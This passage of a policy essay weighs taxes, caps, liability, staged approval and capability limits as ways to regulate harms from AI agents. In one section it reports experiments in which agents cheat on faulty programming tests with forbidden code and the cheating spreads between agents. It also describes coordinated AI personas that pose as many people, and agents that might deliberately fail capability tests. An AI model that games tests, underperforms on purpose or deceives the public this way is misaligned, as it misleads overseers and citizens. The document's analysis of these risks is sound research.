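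The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, and a second set of experiments suggests that audiences do not correct for this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people in 18,978 conversations. The models beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The advantage seems to come from the number of claims the models can make, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much it actually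 had, which is a serious problem for a deposit that recipients can keep.

The effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. If the harm is a changed vote, the charge for a conversation just before an election should be nearly seven times the charge for the same conversation many months earlier.

All these participants had agreed to talk about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks without any attempt at persuasion. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group had a version that argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever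 the subject fitted naturally. The rest kept the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks with the stealthy chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely opinions vary). The stealthy chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Four in ten users never saw it do so. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many openings were no more persuaded than the others, probably because a passing remark is a weak argument. Users also rated this version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

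Velez and colleagues converted the results into votes on an imaginary ballot proposal. Suppose a regulator decides that each vote changed by deceit does $10 of harm (an invented figure, since no real one exists).

| Evidence behind the charge | Votes changed per 100 people | Charge per person |
|---|---|---|
| One open conversation | 21 | $2.10 |
| Eight weeks of stealth, best estimate | 1 | 10 cents |
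| Eight weeks of stealth, top of the 95% range | 3.7 | 37 cents |
| Eight weeks of stealth, bottom of the range | −1.6 | A subsidy of 16 cents |

The charge differs by a factor of 21 depending on which result the regulator uses, and the evidence on stealth is consistent with no effect. Neither figure applies to an agent that writes to strangers, because the experiment studied a company steering its own users. Changing someone's mind is also not a harm in itself. Arguing for or against a basic income is ordinary politics, and the charge would be justified only if the argument deceived people.

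### How many people see the falsehoods

Researchers disagree about how big a problem misinformation is even without AI. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that journalists and public intellectuals overstate how much false content the average person sees and how far it causes wider problems such as polarization. According to Gardiner's *Examining Media Coverage of Misinformation*, the review cites more than 150 journal articles and concludes that the typical user sees very little false content and that exposure is concentrated in extreme communities that look for it. But Scientific American reports that a commentary in the same issue of Nature called online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think.

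The best-known case, Russia's Twitter campaign during the 2016 election, fits the sceptics' account. Gregory Eady and colleagues matched survey answers from about 1,500 American Twitter users with the posts in their feeds at the time. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of exposure to accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, so the average user in that group saw about 230 times as many of these posts as the average user outside it. The study found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. A charge per view would be the same for the two-hundredth post a person sees as for the first, though the two-hundredth probably has less effect.

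There is not yet clear evidence that AI-generated messages have large effects on elections. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concludes that the large effects predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 cycle and that Republican-affiliated groups paid for 90% of the ads. Republicans then lost heavily. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) notes that James Talarico, one of the candidates most often imitated in deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), won the Senate race in Texas. These results are weak evidence about the ads, because nobody knows what the vote would have been without them.

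The harm may be large even when average exposure is low. A shift of one percentage point would decide a close election, and Eady's sample was too small to detect it. Averages are also a poor measure of the harm to a person defamed by a false post. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports experts' worry that voters will begin to doubt genuine recordings. That loss of trust would build up over years from many fakes, and no single video would cause a measurable part of it.

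### When the harm comes from many accounts acting together

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about coordinated AI agents. They accept the finding about Russia's 2016 operation but think it shows the limits of human labour. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adjust to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of these personas, test which wording works, and give people the impression that most of their neighbours hold some opinion. People often adjust their opinions to what others seem to think, so agreement among invented people could persuade where an argument would not.

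Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional but do not measure them. The known operations are less advanced. In October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fake news stories, some of which legitimate outlets published (Ahmed 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). People still chose the targets and gave the orders. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of risks in Africa, classifies such operations as coordinated synthetic personas and reserves "swarm" for agents that adapt with some independence.

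If the warning is right, a charge based on the falsehood of each message would miss the harm, because every post in a swarm could be a sincere-sounding opinion that no fact-checker could fault. The deception is that one operator is posing as a thousand people, so the number of accounts is a better basis for the charge than the number of messages.

### Charging for accounts and advertising

Schroeder and colleagues suggest "symbolic subscription fees" to deter botnets. At $8 a month per account, a swarm of 5,000 personas would cost $480,000 a year, enough to ruin an operator who earns fractions of a cent per message. Accounts for seven invented journalists would cost $672 a year, which any government can afford. An account fee therefore deters operations that need many accounts but not those that need only a few convincing identities. It is also a burden on honest users with little money.

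When people treat payment as proof of identity, a fee can help deceivers more than it deters them, as happened at Twitter. In November 2022 the company began selling the blue checkmark, which had until then marked accounts whose owners it had verified, for $8 a month. Within days someone bought one for an account in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. The checkmark made the announcement more believable, and the real company had to deny it. Twitter suspended the sales for about a month. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the checkmark without meaningful identity checks.

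Advertising is easier to charge for, because the platform or broadcaster already bills a known customer and keeps a record of the audience. But the buyers are well funded. The figures in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) imply an average of about $470,000 per ad by early October. A 10% tax on the $187 million that campaigns eventually spent would have raised $18.7 million and probably stopped few of the ads, since a campaign that expects to win a Senate seat has a great deal to gain. It would also have taxed honest ads that used AI for the pictures. Agents that post for free would have owed no tax, so a higher rate would give campaigns a reason to use them instead.

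### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

WhatsApp's forwarding limits are the clearest example of a cap on how far a message travels. In July 2018 WhatsApp limited forwarding to 20 chats at once and tested a limit of five in India, where people forwarded more than anywhere else, according to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* and The Jakarta Post (2020). It extended the limit of five to everyone in January 2019. In April 2020, during the pandemic, it let users forward "highly forwarded" messages to only one chat at a time. The aim was to give accurate information time to catch up, according to MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020).

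WhatsApp attributed a 25% fall in forwarded messages to the limit of five chats. It said the limit of one chat cut highly forwarded messages by 70% worldwide, a figure that 9to5Google (2020) reported within three weeks of the change. Both figures come from the company's own counts of forwards, true and false together, and do not measure how many people a falsehood reached. Gadgets 360 noted that users could still copy a message and paste it into any number of chats, and a pasted message would not count as a forward.

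*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) independently tested WhatsApp's limit of five forwards, using a model of how diseases spread and WhatsApp data from Brazil, India and Indonesia. It found that the limit delays a message considerably but does not stop highly viral content from spreading through public groups.

A limit on forwarding can stop some messages but only slow others. Suppose each chat has ten readers and 4% of readers forward a message to five chats each. Each reader then leads to two new ones on average, and the message spreads. With a limit of one chat, each reader leads to only 0.4 new ones, and the message dies out. If 25% of readers forward a rumour, each reader leads to 12.5 new ones without the limit and 2.5 with it, so the rumour spreads either way. Starting from one reader, the sixth round of forwarding is the first to add a million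 new readers without the limit, and the sixteenth is the first with it. If a round takes a few hours, the limit gains a day or two, which can be enough for a correction.

The arithmetic of forwarding is an argument for a cap over a price. While each reader leads to fewer than one new reader on average, the total audience stays finite. It is five times the first audience when each reader leads to 0.8 others and twenty times when each leads to 0.95. Above one, it grows until there is no one left to reach. Harm therefore rises steeply as forwarding nears that point, as it does for a server near capacity, and a fee based on a wrong estimate of people's eagerness to forward could let a message pass it.

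All these measurements predate AI agents. The limits worked largely because forwarding one chat at a time is tedious for people, but an agent can paste a message into hundreds of chats with almost no effort. It can also reword each copy so that it isn't counted as the same message. To have the same effect on agents, the limit would have to apply to everything an account sends to new recipients.

### Bans and labels

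Governments have mostly responded to AI-made content with bans and labelling requirements. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers chatbots, synthetic content and deepfakes. Ropes & Gray summarises its purpose as letting people know when they are dealing with a machine or looking at a fake. The EU postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the substance of the transparency duties did not change. A grace period for machine-readable marks on AI output ended on 2 December 2026, according to Usercentrics, which sells compliance software. Text that a person has reviewed before publication can be exempt. The act also does not treat people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as "deployers", so a hobbyist like the operator behind the post about Shambaugh may have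 no duty to label anything.

China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, give platforms more of the work. Companies that generate content with AI must attach a visible label and hidden data to it. Platforms must check posts for the hidden data. They must mark a post as AI-generated if they find that data, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, and as suspected AI-generated if they detect other signs of AI generation. A user can obtain content without the visible label by accepting responsibility for labelling it, and the company must then keep a record for at least six months.

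The United States has no federal law on AI in elections, as Bode and Groome (2026) note in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, and many AI-generated ads carry no label because state laws vary. It does have a rule on calls. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, which generally forbids artificial-voice calls to mobile phones unless the recipient has agreed. Recipients can sue for $500 per call. (Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, trial courts no longer have to follow the commission's reading of that law.)

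A labelling duty does not require anyone to measure harm, but it may not reduce the harm much. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that in earlier studies, labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Detection is also unreliable. Ahmed reports that in tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, most chatbots failed to recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. A manipulator who removes the labels therefore runs little risk of being caught, while honest publishers bear the cost of compliance.

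### The danger in a tax on speech

If a tax tracked the harm of each message, officials would have to decide which content to tax more heavily. Politicians would then set the tax on criticism of themselves. This is a practical danger, since Schroeder and colleagues count domestic political elites among the most prolific sources of misleading information.

In 1934 Louisiana, influenced by Senator Huey Long, imposed a 2% tax on the advertising income of publications that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. The tax applied to 13 newspapers, 12 of which had opposed Long, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Grosjean v. American Press* (1936). In *Minneapolis Star* (1983) the Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that exempted the first $100,000 worth a publisher used each year, which left one company paying about two-thirds of the total. Nobody had shown that Minnesota meant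 to punish the paper, but the Court held that the power to single out the press was dangerous even without that motive.

In 1987 the Court rejected an Arkansas sales tax that applied to general magazines but exempted religious, professional, trade and sports magazines, because officials had to examine a magazine's content to know whether the tax applied. In 1991 it allowed the state to extend its general sales tax to cable television while newspapers stayed exempt, because the tax was broad and did not depend on content. An American court might therefore uphold a flat charge on every message, though such a charge would track the harm badly. Courts would be most likely to strike down the charge that Pigou's theory recommends, because its rate would depend on the damage each message does.

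Caps and bans face the same objection, as India's limit on personal text messages did. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content. The law had required courts to decide which fakes were misleading and which were satire.

### Limits that need no ruling on truth

A platform can enforce a forwarding limit with only a counter. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that it cannot read them, and its limit applies to rumours and corrections alike. The limit also slows urgent true warnings, a delay that would matter most in an emergency. Limiting how many new recipients each account can message has the same advantage and drawback, but it also needs some check that one operator does not hold thousands of accounts.

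Checking that accounts belong to real people can be intrusive. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identification, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may depend on anonymity. They propose letting people prove once that a real person holds the account and then post under any name, with repeated checks to catch stolen accounts. A platform could also look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent and remove those that share a hidden operator, whatever they post. But genuine protest movements also act together in bursts, so platforms would need to publish their methods, let outsiders audit them and give people a way to appeal.

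Rules against impersonation require more judgement, because someone has to decide whether a voice or face is recognisably a real person's and whether that person agreed, and satire needs an exemption. The American rule on artificial voices does not require those decisions. A court has to establish only that a machine produced the voice and that the recipient had not agreed to the call, so even a call that gave the correct polling hours would break the rule.

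## Severe and irreversible harms: whether there is time to learn and correct

A platform that charges too little for messages can raise the fee the day after complaints rise. Trial and error works less well when harm is rare and very large, such as an agent shutting down a hospital's computers, or when nobody can reverse it, such as the publication of medical records. By the time a regulator has seen enough incidents to set the right fee, most of the damage may have happened.

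### When a few incidents do most of the harm

Suppose a million agent tasks lead to 1,000 incidents that each cost other people $1,000. The table compares a case where incidents that cost ten times as much are one-fifth as common with a case where they are one-twentieth as common.

| Cost of one incident | Incidents per million tasks (5 times as rare) | Total cost | Incidents per million tasks (20 times as rare) | Total cost |
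|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000 | $1 million | 1,000 | $1 million |
| $10,000 | 200 | $2 million | 50 | $500,000 |
| $100,000 | 40 | $4 million | 2.5 | $250,000 |
| $1 million | 8 | $8 million | 0.125 | $125,000 |
| $10 million | 1.6 | $16 million | 0.006 | $62,500 |
| $100 million | 0.32 | $32 million | 0.0003 | $31,250 |
| $1 billion | 0.064 | $64 million | 0.00002 | $15,625 |

If incidents become 20 times as rare with each tenfold increase in cost, a fee of $2 per task covers all the harm, and nearly all of that harm comes from incidents the regulator sees often. If they become only 5 times as rare, the fee has to be $127, and half of that covers billion-dollar incidents that happen about once in 16 million tasks. There is about a two in three chance that the first million tasks include no incident above $10 million, and the regulator would then estimate the harm at only about $31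 per task. If a $10 billion incident is also possible, the right fee doubles to $255. In this case, the fee depends mostly on the worst incident the regulator thinks possible, for which it has no data.

Statisticians call this kind of distribution heavy-tailed. In 2009 Weitzman argued that heavy tails can undermine cost-benefit analysis of climate change. Losing a dollar hurts more the poorer people are, so ruinous outcomes dominate the expected loss unless they are rare enough. In his model, they make the expected loss infinite. Putting an upper limit on the possible loss makes the expected loss finite, but its size then depends heavily on that limit.

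### Learning before adopting

Delay can help if people find out in the meantime whether a technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may be dangerous. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new one is dangerous, a disaster happens at some unknown date, and from then on the technology does more harm than good in every sector that uses it. Some sectors can switch back, but others cannot. For example, they suggest that schools may be unable to remove language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

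In this model, every year without a disaster is mildly good news. If the chance of danger is μ₀ at the start and a dangerous technology causes its disaster at a rate of λ a year, the chance of danger after t quiet years is

μ = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀).

A sector should switch when its extra output this year exceeds μ × λ × η × loss. Here η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the loss is the present value of what it would lose by being stuck. As μ falls, sectors switch one after another, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

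In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the new technology initially has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it causes a disaster after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using it would be stuck with it. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The shares below follow from their formula.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Sectors that should have switched, if it improves 2.6% a year | Sectors that should have switched, if it improves 3.8% a year |
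|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After the first few decades, the faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the potential damage grows faster. When output grows quickly, most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so delaying now sacrifices little by comparison.

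The decades in the table are illustrative, since the growth rates come from a 2023 forecast and nobody knows the other figures. The argument for going slowly also depends on people learning about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this mainly for simplicity.

### Why one tax for all uses falls short

Unregulated firms in the model adopt too early because they ignore the damage that falls on others. A separate tax for each sector, equal to that expected damage, would correct this, but the regulator would have to know the damage in every sector. In the example where the technology improves by 2.6% a year, a sector whose damage to others would be twice its output would face a tax that starts at 71% of output and falls to 30% after 20 years without a disaster. If the technology improved by 3.8% a year, the tax would start at 500%.

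A uniform tax requires less information, but it may allow the wrong uses, as a single fee did with the clinic and the fraudster. Suppose a company gains $10 a day from each of two agents, one that answers customers' questions and one that posts political messages. The customer agent's expected harm is $2, and the company bears $1 of it in lost customers. The political agent's expected harm is $20, and the company bears none of it. A daily tax below $9 allows both agents, and a tax above $10 stops both. A tax between $9 and $10 stops the customer agent and allows the political one.

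Acemoglu and Lensman show that a uniform tax can reach the best outcome only if firms bear more of the damage in uses where the total damage is larger. They suspect that the opposite is true of disinformation, which can damage democracy while making money for social media companies. They therefore propose forbidding the most dangerous uses until a set date, by which time people should know more, and allowing the others. This always does better than no rule if the date and the boundary between forbidden and allowed uses are well chosen, and adding a uniform tax generally improves it. In the example, the regulator would forbid the political agent for now and charge the company $1 a day for the customer agent.

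### Operators who cannot pay for the damage

Liability also avoids the need to estimate the harm, by making whoever caused the damage pay for it afterwards. Suppose a task brings an operator $100,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million, so the task should not go ahead. An operator that would have to pay the full $1 billion would not start it. But an operator with only $5 million can lose no more than that, so its expected payment is $5,000, and it would go ahead.

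Compulsory insurance would make operators pay in advance, but the insurer would have to estimate the 1 in 1,000 chance, which the regulator could not do.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that liability can also fail when the developer could pay for all the harm. Making developers pay afterwards leads to the best outcome if they can pay in full and share society's view of the risks, but they may be more optimistic. Suppose an AI system is worth $100 million a year to its developer and users, and would do $1 billion of harm a year if dangerous. The regulator puts the chance of danger at 20% and the developer at 5%. Either a full release or a trial with 1% of users would reveal within a year whether the system is dangerous, and the developer could then withdraw it.

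| Choice in the first year | Value over two years, as the regulator expects it | Value over two years, as the developer expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | −$20 million | $145 million |
| Trial with 1% of users | $79 million | $95.5 million |
| No release in either year | $0 | $0 |

The developer releases the system to everyone, even though it would be liable for all the damage, because it thinks it probably won't have to pay.

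A tax in advance would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, but the regulator cannot see how optimistic they are, and each developer would gain by pretending to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow a full release or only a trial with a fixed number of users. After seeing the results, it approves the system or orders its withdrawal. They cite similar arrangements in finance, where more than 50 regulators let firms try new products on a limited number of customers, and for self-driving cars. (A tax could copy the result if it took all the developer's revenue for choosing the wrong number of users, but that would be a limit in the form of a tax.)

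Staged approval works in the model because withdrawing the system ends the harm. It protects much less well against an agent that has already copied a database or released a computer virus. The trial also has to be large enough to reveal the danger. If an agent causes a disaster once in a million tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of showing it.

### The case for liability

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. He models two competing technologies, either of which may turn out to be harmful. In his model, liability does at least as well as a tax, a tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on use does better than a ban on research. This ranking holds even when those who cause harm can pay for only part of the damage.

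Bans do badly because a harmful technology can still be worth using once it has improved enough. The tax does worse than liability because Gans assumes that a regulator can tax only harm it has evidence of. Suppose technology A is worth $24 per use and does $16 of known harm, while technology B is worth $12 and has a 50% chance of doing $16 of harm. A is better because its net benefit is $8, compared with an expected $4 for B. With a $16 tax on A and none on B, users gain $8 from A and $12 from B, so they choose B. Under liability, they must also pay if B does harm. Even if they can pay no more than the $12 they gain, their expected payment for B is $6. That leaves them $6, less than the $8 they gain from A, so they choose A.

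In this model, the harm is at most twice the value of a single improvement, so a user who can pay only that value still covers at least half the harm. The operator with $5 million would cover only half a percent of the billion-dollar damage. Gans accepts that the case for prohibition is stronger when the harm exceeds the value of even an improved technology.

The more basic disagreement is about how people learn. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a companion paper from 2024, Gans points out that Acemoglu and Lensman assume people can learn about harms just by waiting. If the danger shows only when people use the technology, they learn nothing by delaying, and it can be better to adopt faster to find out.

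In a two-year example, suppose a technology is worth $1 million a year and has a 15% chance of doing $10 million of harm a year. If everyone uses it, or if someone tests it without harming anyone, people will learn by the end of the first year whether it is dangerous. If fewer people use it, the chance of finding out is proportionally smaller.

| | People can stop using it | People cannot stop using it |
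|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals the danger | Adopt at once (expected value $350,000) | Never adopt ($0) |
| Tests reveal the danger without use | Test for a year, then adopt if safe ($850,000) | Test for a year, then adopt if safe ($850,000) |

Whether people can stop using agents later decides whether they should adopt them at once or never, but only if they cannot test them first. This suggests different rules for different uses of agents. A laboratory can test whether an agent can break into a computer network, so requiring that test before release makes sense. Laboratory tests are unlikely to show how a town's residents will react to thousands of agents posting online, but a platform can remove the accounts if it goes badly. A gradual release with liability suits that case better, provided that someone can find the operators and make them pay.

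### Waiting to act and waiting to regulate

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) explains that, under uncertainty, two kinds of irreversibility have opposite effects on when to regulate. If a rule would force firms to spend money they can never recover, regulators have a reason to wait for better information before imposing it. Lasting harm is a reason to act early, even when the rule fails an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits.

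There can be a strong reason to wait. In Pindyck's basic model, the harm from pollution rises and falls unpredictably, and the cost of the policy can't be recovered. If the harm has no upward trend, typically changes by 20% a year, and the regulator discounts the future at 4% a year, the regulator should wait until the policy's benefits are twice its cost. With no uncertainty, benefits equal to the cost would be enough.

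Many limits on AI agents are easy to reverse. A platform that forbids agents to email strangers can allow it again next month, and the main loss is a month of useful emails. When a limit is this easy to reverse and the harm from waiting could be permanent, Pindyck's argument favours acting early. A national registry of agents would be harder to reverse because firms would have spent money on joining it, so there is more reason to wait before creating one.

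Operators' spending on compliance also affects the choice between a tax and a cap, but only slightly. In *The Irrelevance of Irreversibility*, Baldursson and von der Fehr (2004) let some firms cut pollution by buying equipment they cannot resell. Under a fixed tax, these firms know what the equipment will save them, while the changing price of tradable quotas makes them hesitate to buy it. At an interest rate of 5%, this means a cap becomes better once the harm slope is about 2% steeper than the cost slope, instead of when the two are equal. The shape of the harm matters far more. Baldursson and von der Fehr find that quotas are best if damage grows without limit once pollution passes a critical level.

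### Cheating that spreads between agents

Harm may rise steeply partly because agents can copy each other's bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty automatic test, which only forbidden code could pass. On one widely used model, 7% of agents working alone cheated. The rate was 94% among agents who could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, and 4% among those who saw only honest work.

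Catching the cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the team's record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat themselves. Warnings from honest agents worked better. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

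These results imply that harm can grow faster than the number of agents. Suppose each agent in a group has a 1% chance of cheating on its own, and once one does, 40% of the group ends up cheating.

| Agents in the group | Chance that anyone starts | Average number of cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 25 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 400 |

Going from 10 to 100 agents in a group multiplies the cheating by 66. Ten separate groups of ten would produce about four cheats in total on average, compared with 25 in a single group of 100. A fee per agent would be the same either way, so a limit on how many agents can see each other's work would address this harm better.

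The evidence has gaps, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems. When agents in teams of 256 had no earlier work to look at, only 2 of 159 cheated, so group size alone does not explain the cheating. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat.

Real incidents provide similar but less clear evidence. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a swarm of agents that shared a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted agents that were misbehaving anyway. Even so, Vaid's comparison of agents alone and in teams is a problem for staged approval, because testing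 agents one at a time would have missed most of the cheating.

### How quickly a rule goes out of date

Staged approval also depends on people later using the same system that was tested in the trial. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, or roughly tenfold a year. If that continues, a law that takes two years to pass will apply to agents that can handle tasks 100 times as long as when it was proposed. A year without a disaster is much weaker evidence of safety if agents can handle tasks ten times as long by the end of it. Approval would have to cover each major new version, and trials would have to be short.

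A tax and a cap go out of date in different ways. In the first example of messages, both rules led to 4,000 a day, which was the ideal number. Suppose that each doubling in what agents can do makes every message worth 1 cent more to its operator, and that the harm stays the same. (Nobody has measured the real relationship.)

| Time since the rule was set | Ideal messages per day | Messages under the 6-cent tax | Messages under the cap | Daily loss under either rule |
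|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 4,500 | 5,000 | 4,000 | $2.50 |
| 1 year | 5,667 | 7,333 | 4,000 | $28 |
| 2 years | 7,333 | 10,667 | 4,000 | $111 |

Between updates, the tax lets through more and more harmful messages, while the cap blocks more and more valuable ones. The loss grows with the square of the time since the last update, so updating the rule every 3.6 months instead of every year cuts the average loss to about an eleventh. If better agents also make each message more harmful, the cap does better, as Weitzman's footnote implies.

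A slow regulator can use either a price or a cap for ordinary spam and accept the loss. When the harm may be permanent, allowing too much is the worse mistake, because the regulator can raise a cap later but cannot undo the harm. That favours starting with a low cap and a fixed date for reviewing it.

### A limit on capability

Leaders of AI companies have proposed limits on what AI systems can do, which would apply before anyone decides how to use the systems. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would need safeguards in place before each increase. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases, in a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned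 AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

The proposal resembles two-stage approval with many stages, applied to a whole industry. Its economic justification would be that harm jumps at some level of ability nobody can locate in advance, so a fee could easily let companies exceed that level. Other rules would also go out of date more slowly. But companies outside the agreement could carry on, and those inside would give up more revenue the longer the limit held.

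On the same day, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones. At METR's rate, the length of tasks models can handle grows by about 30% in six weeks and 9% in 14 days, so these pauses give safety researchers a little more time but are not a cap.

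A limit on capability needs a unit, just as a tax on messages does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model with a perplexity of 10 predicts the next piece of text about as well as a guess among ten equally likely options. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He expects a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. A company could then make its agents much better at breaking into computers without changing their perplexity.

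Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has a true scale, on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. An agreement that AI may be "10% better than people" would therefore have no fixed meaning. A limit on a particular ability doesn't need such a scale. For example, a regulator can forbid the release of any agent that breaks into a standard test network, without measuring how much better it is than the last one. Companies could still train an agent to fail to break in, so the regulator would have to keep changing the network and check that the agent was really trying.
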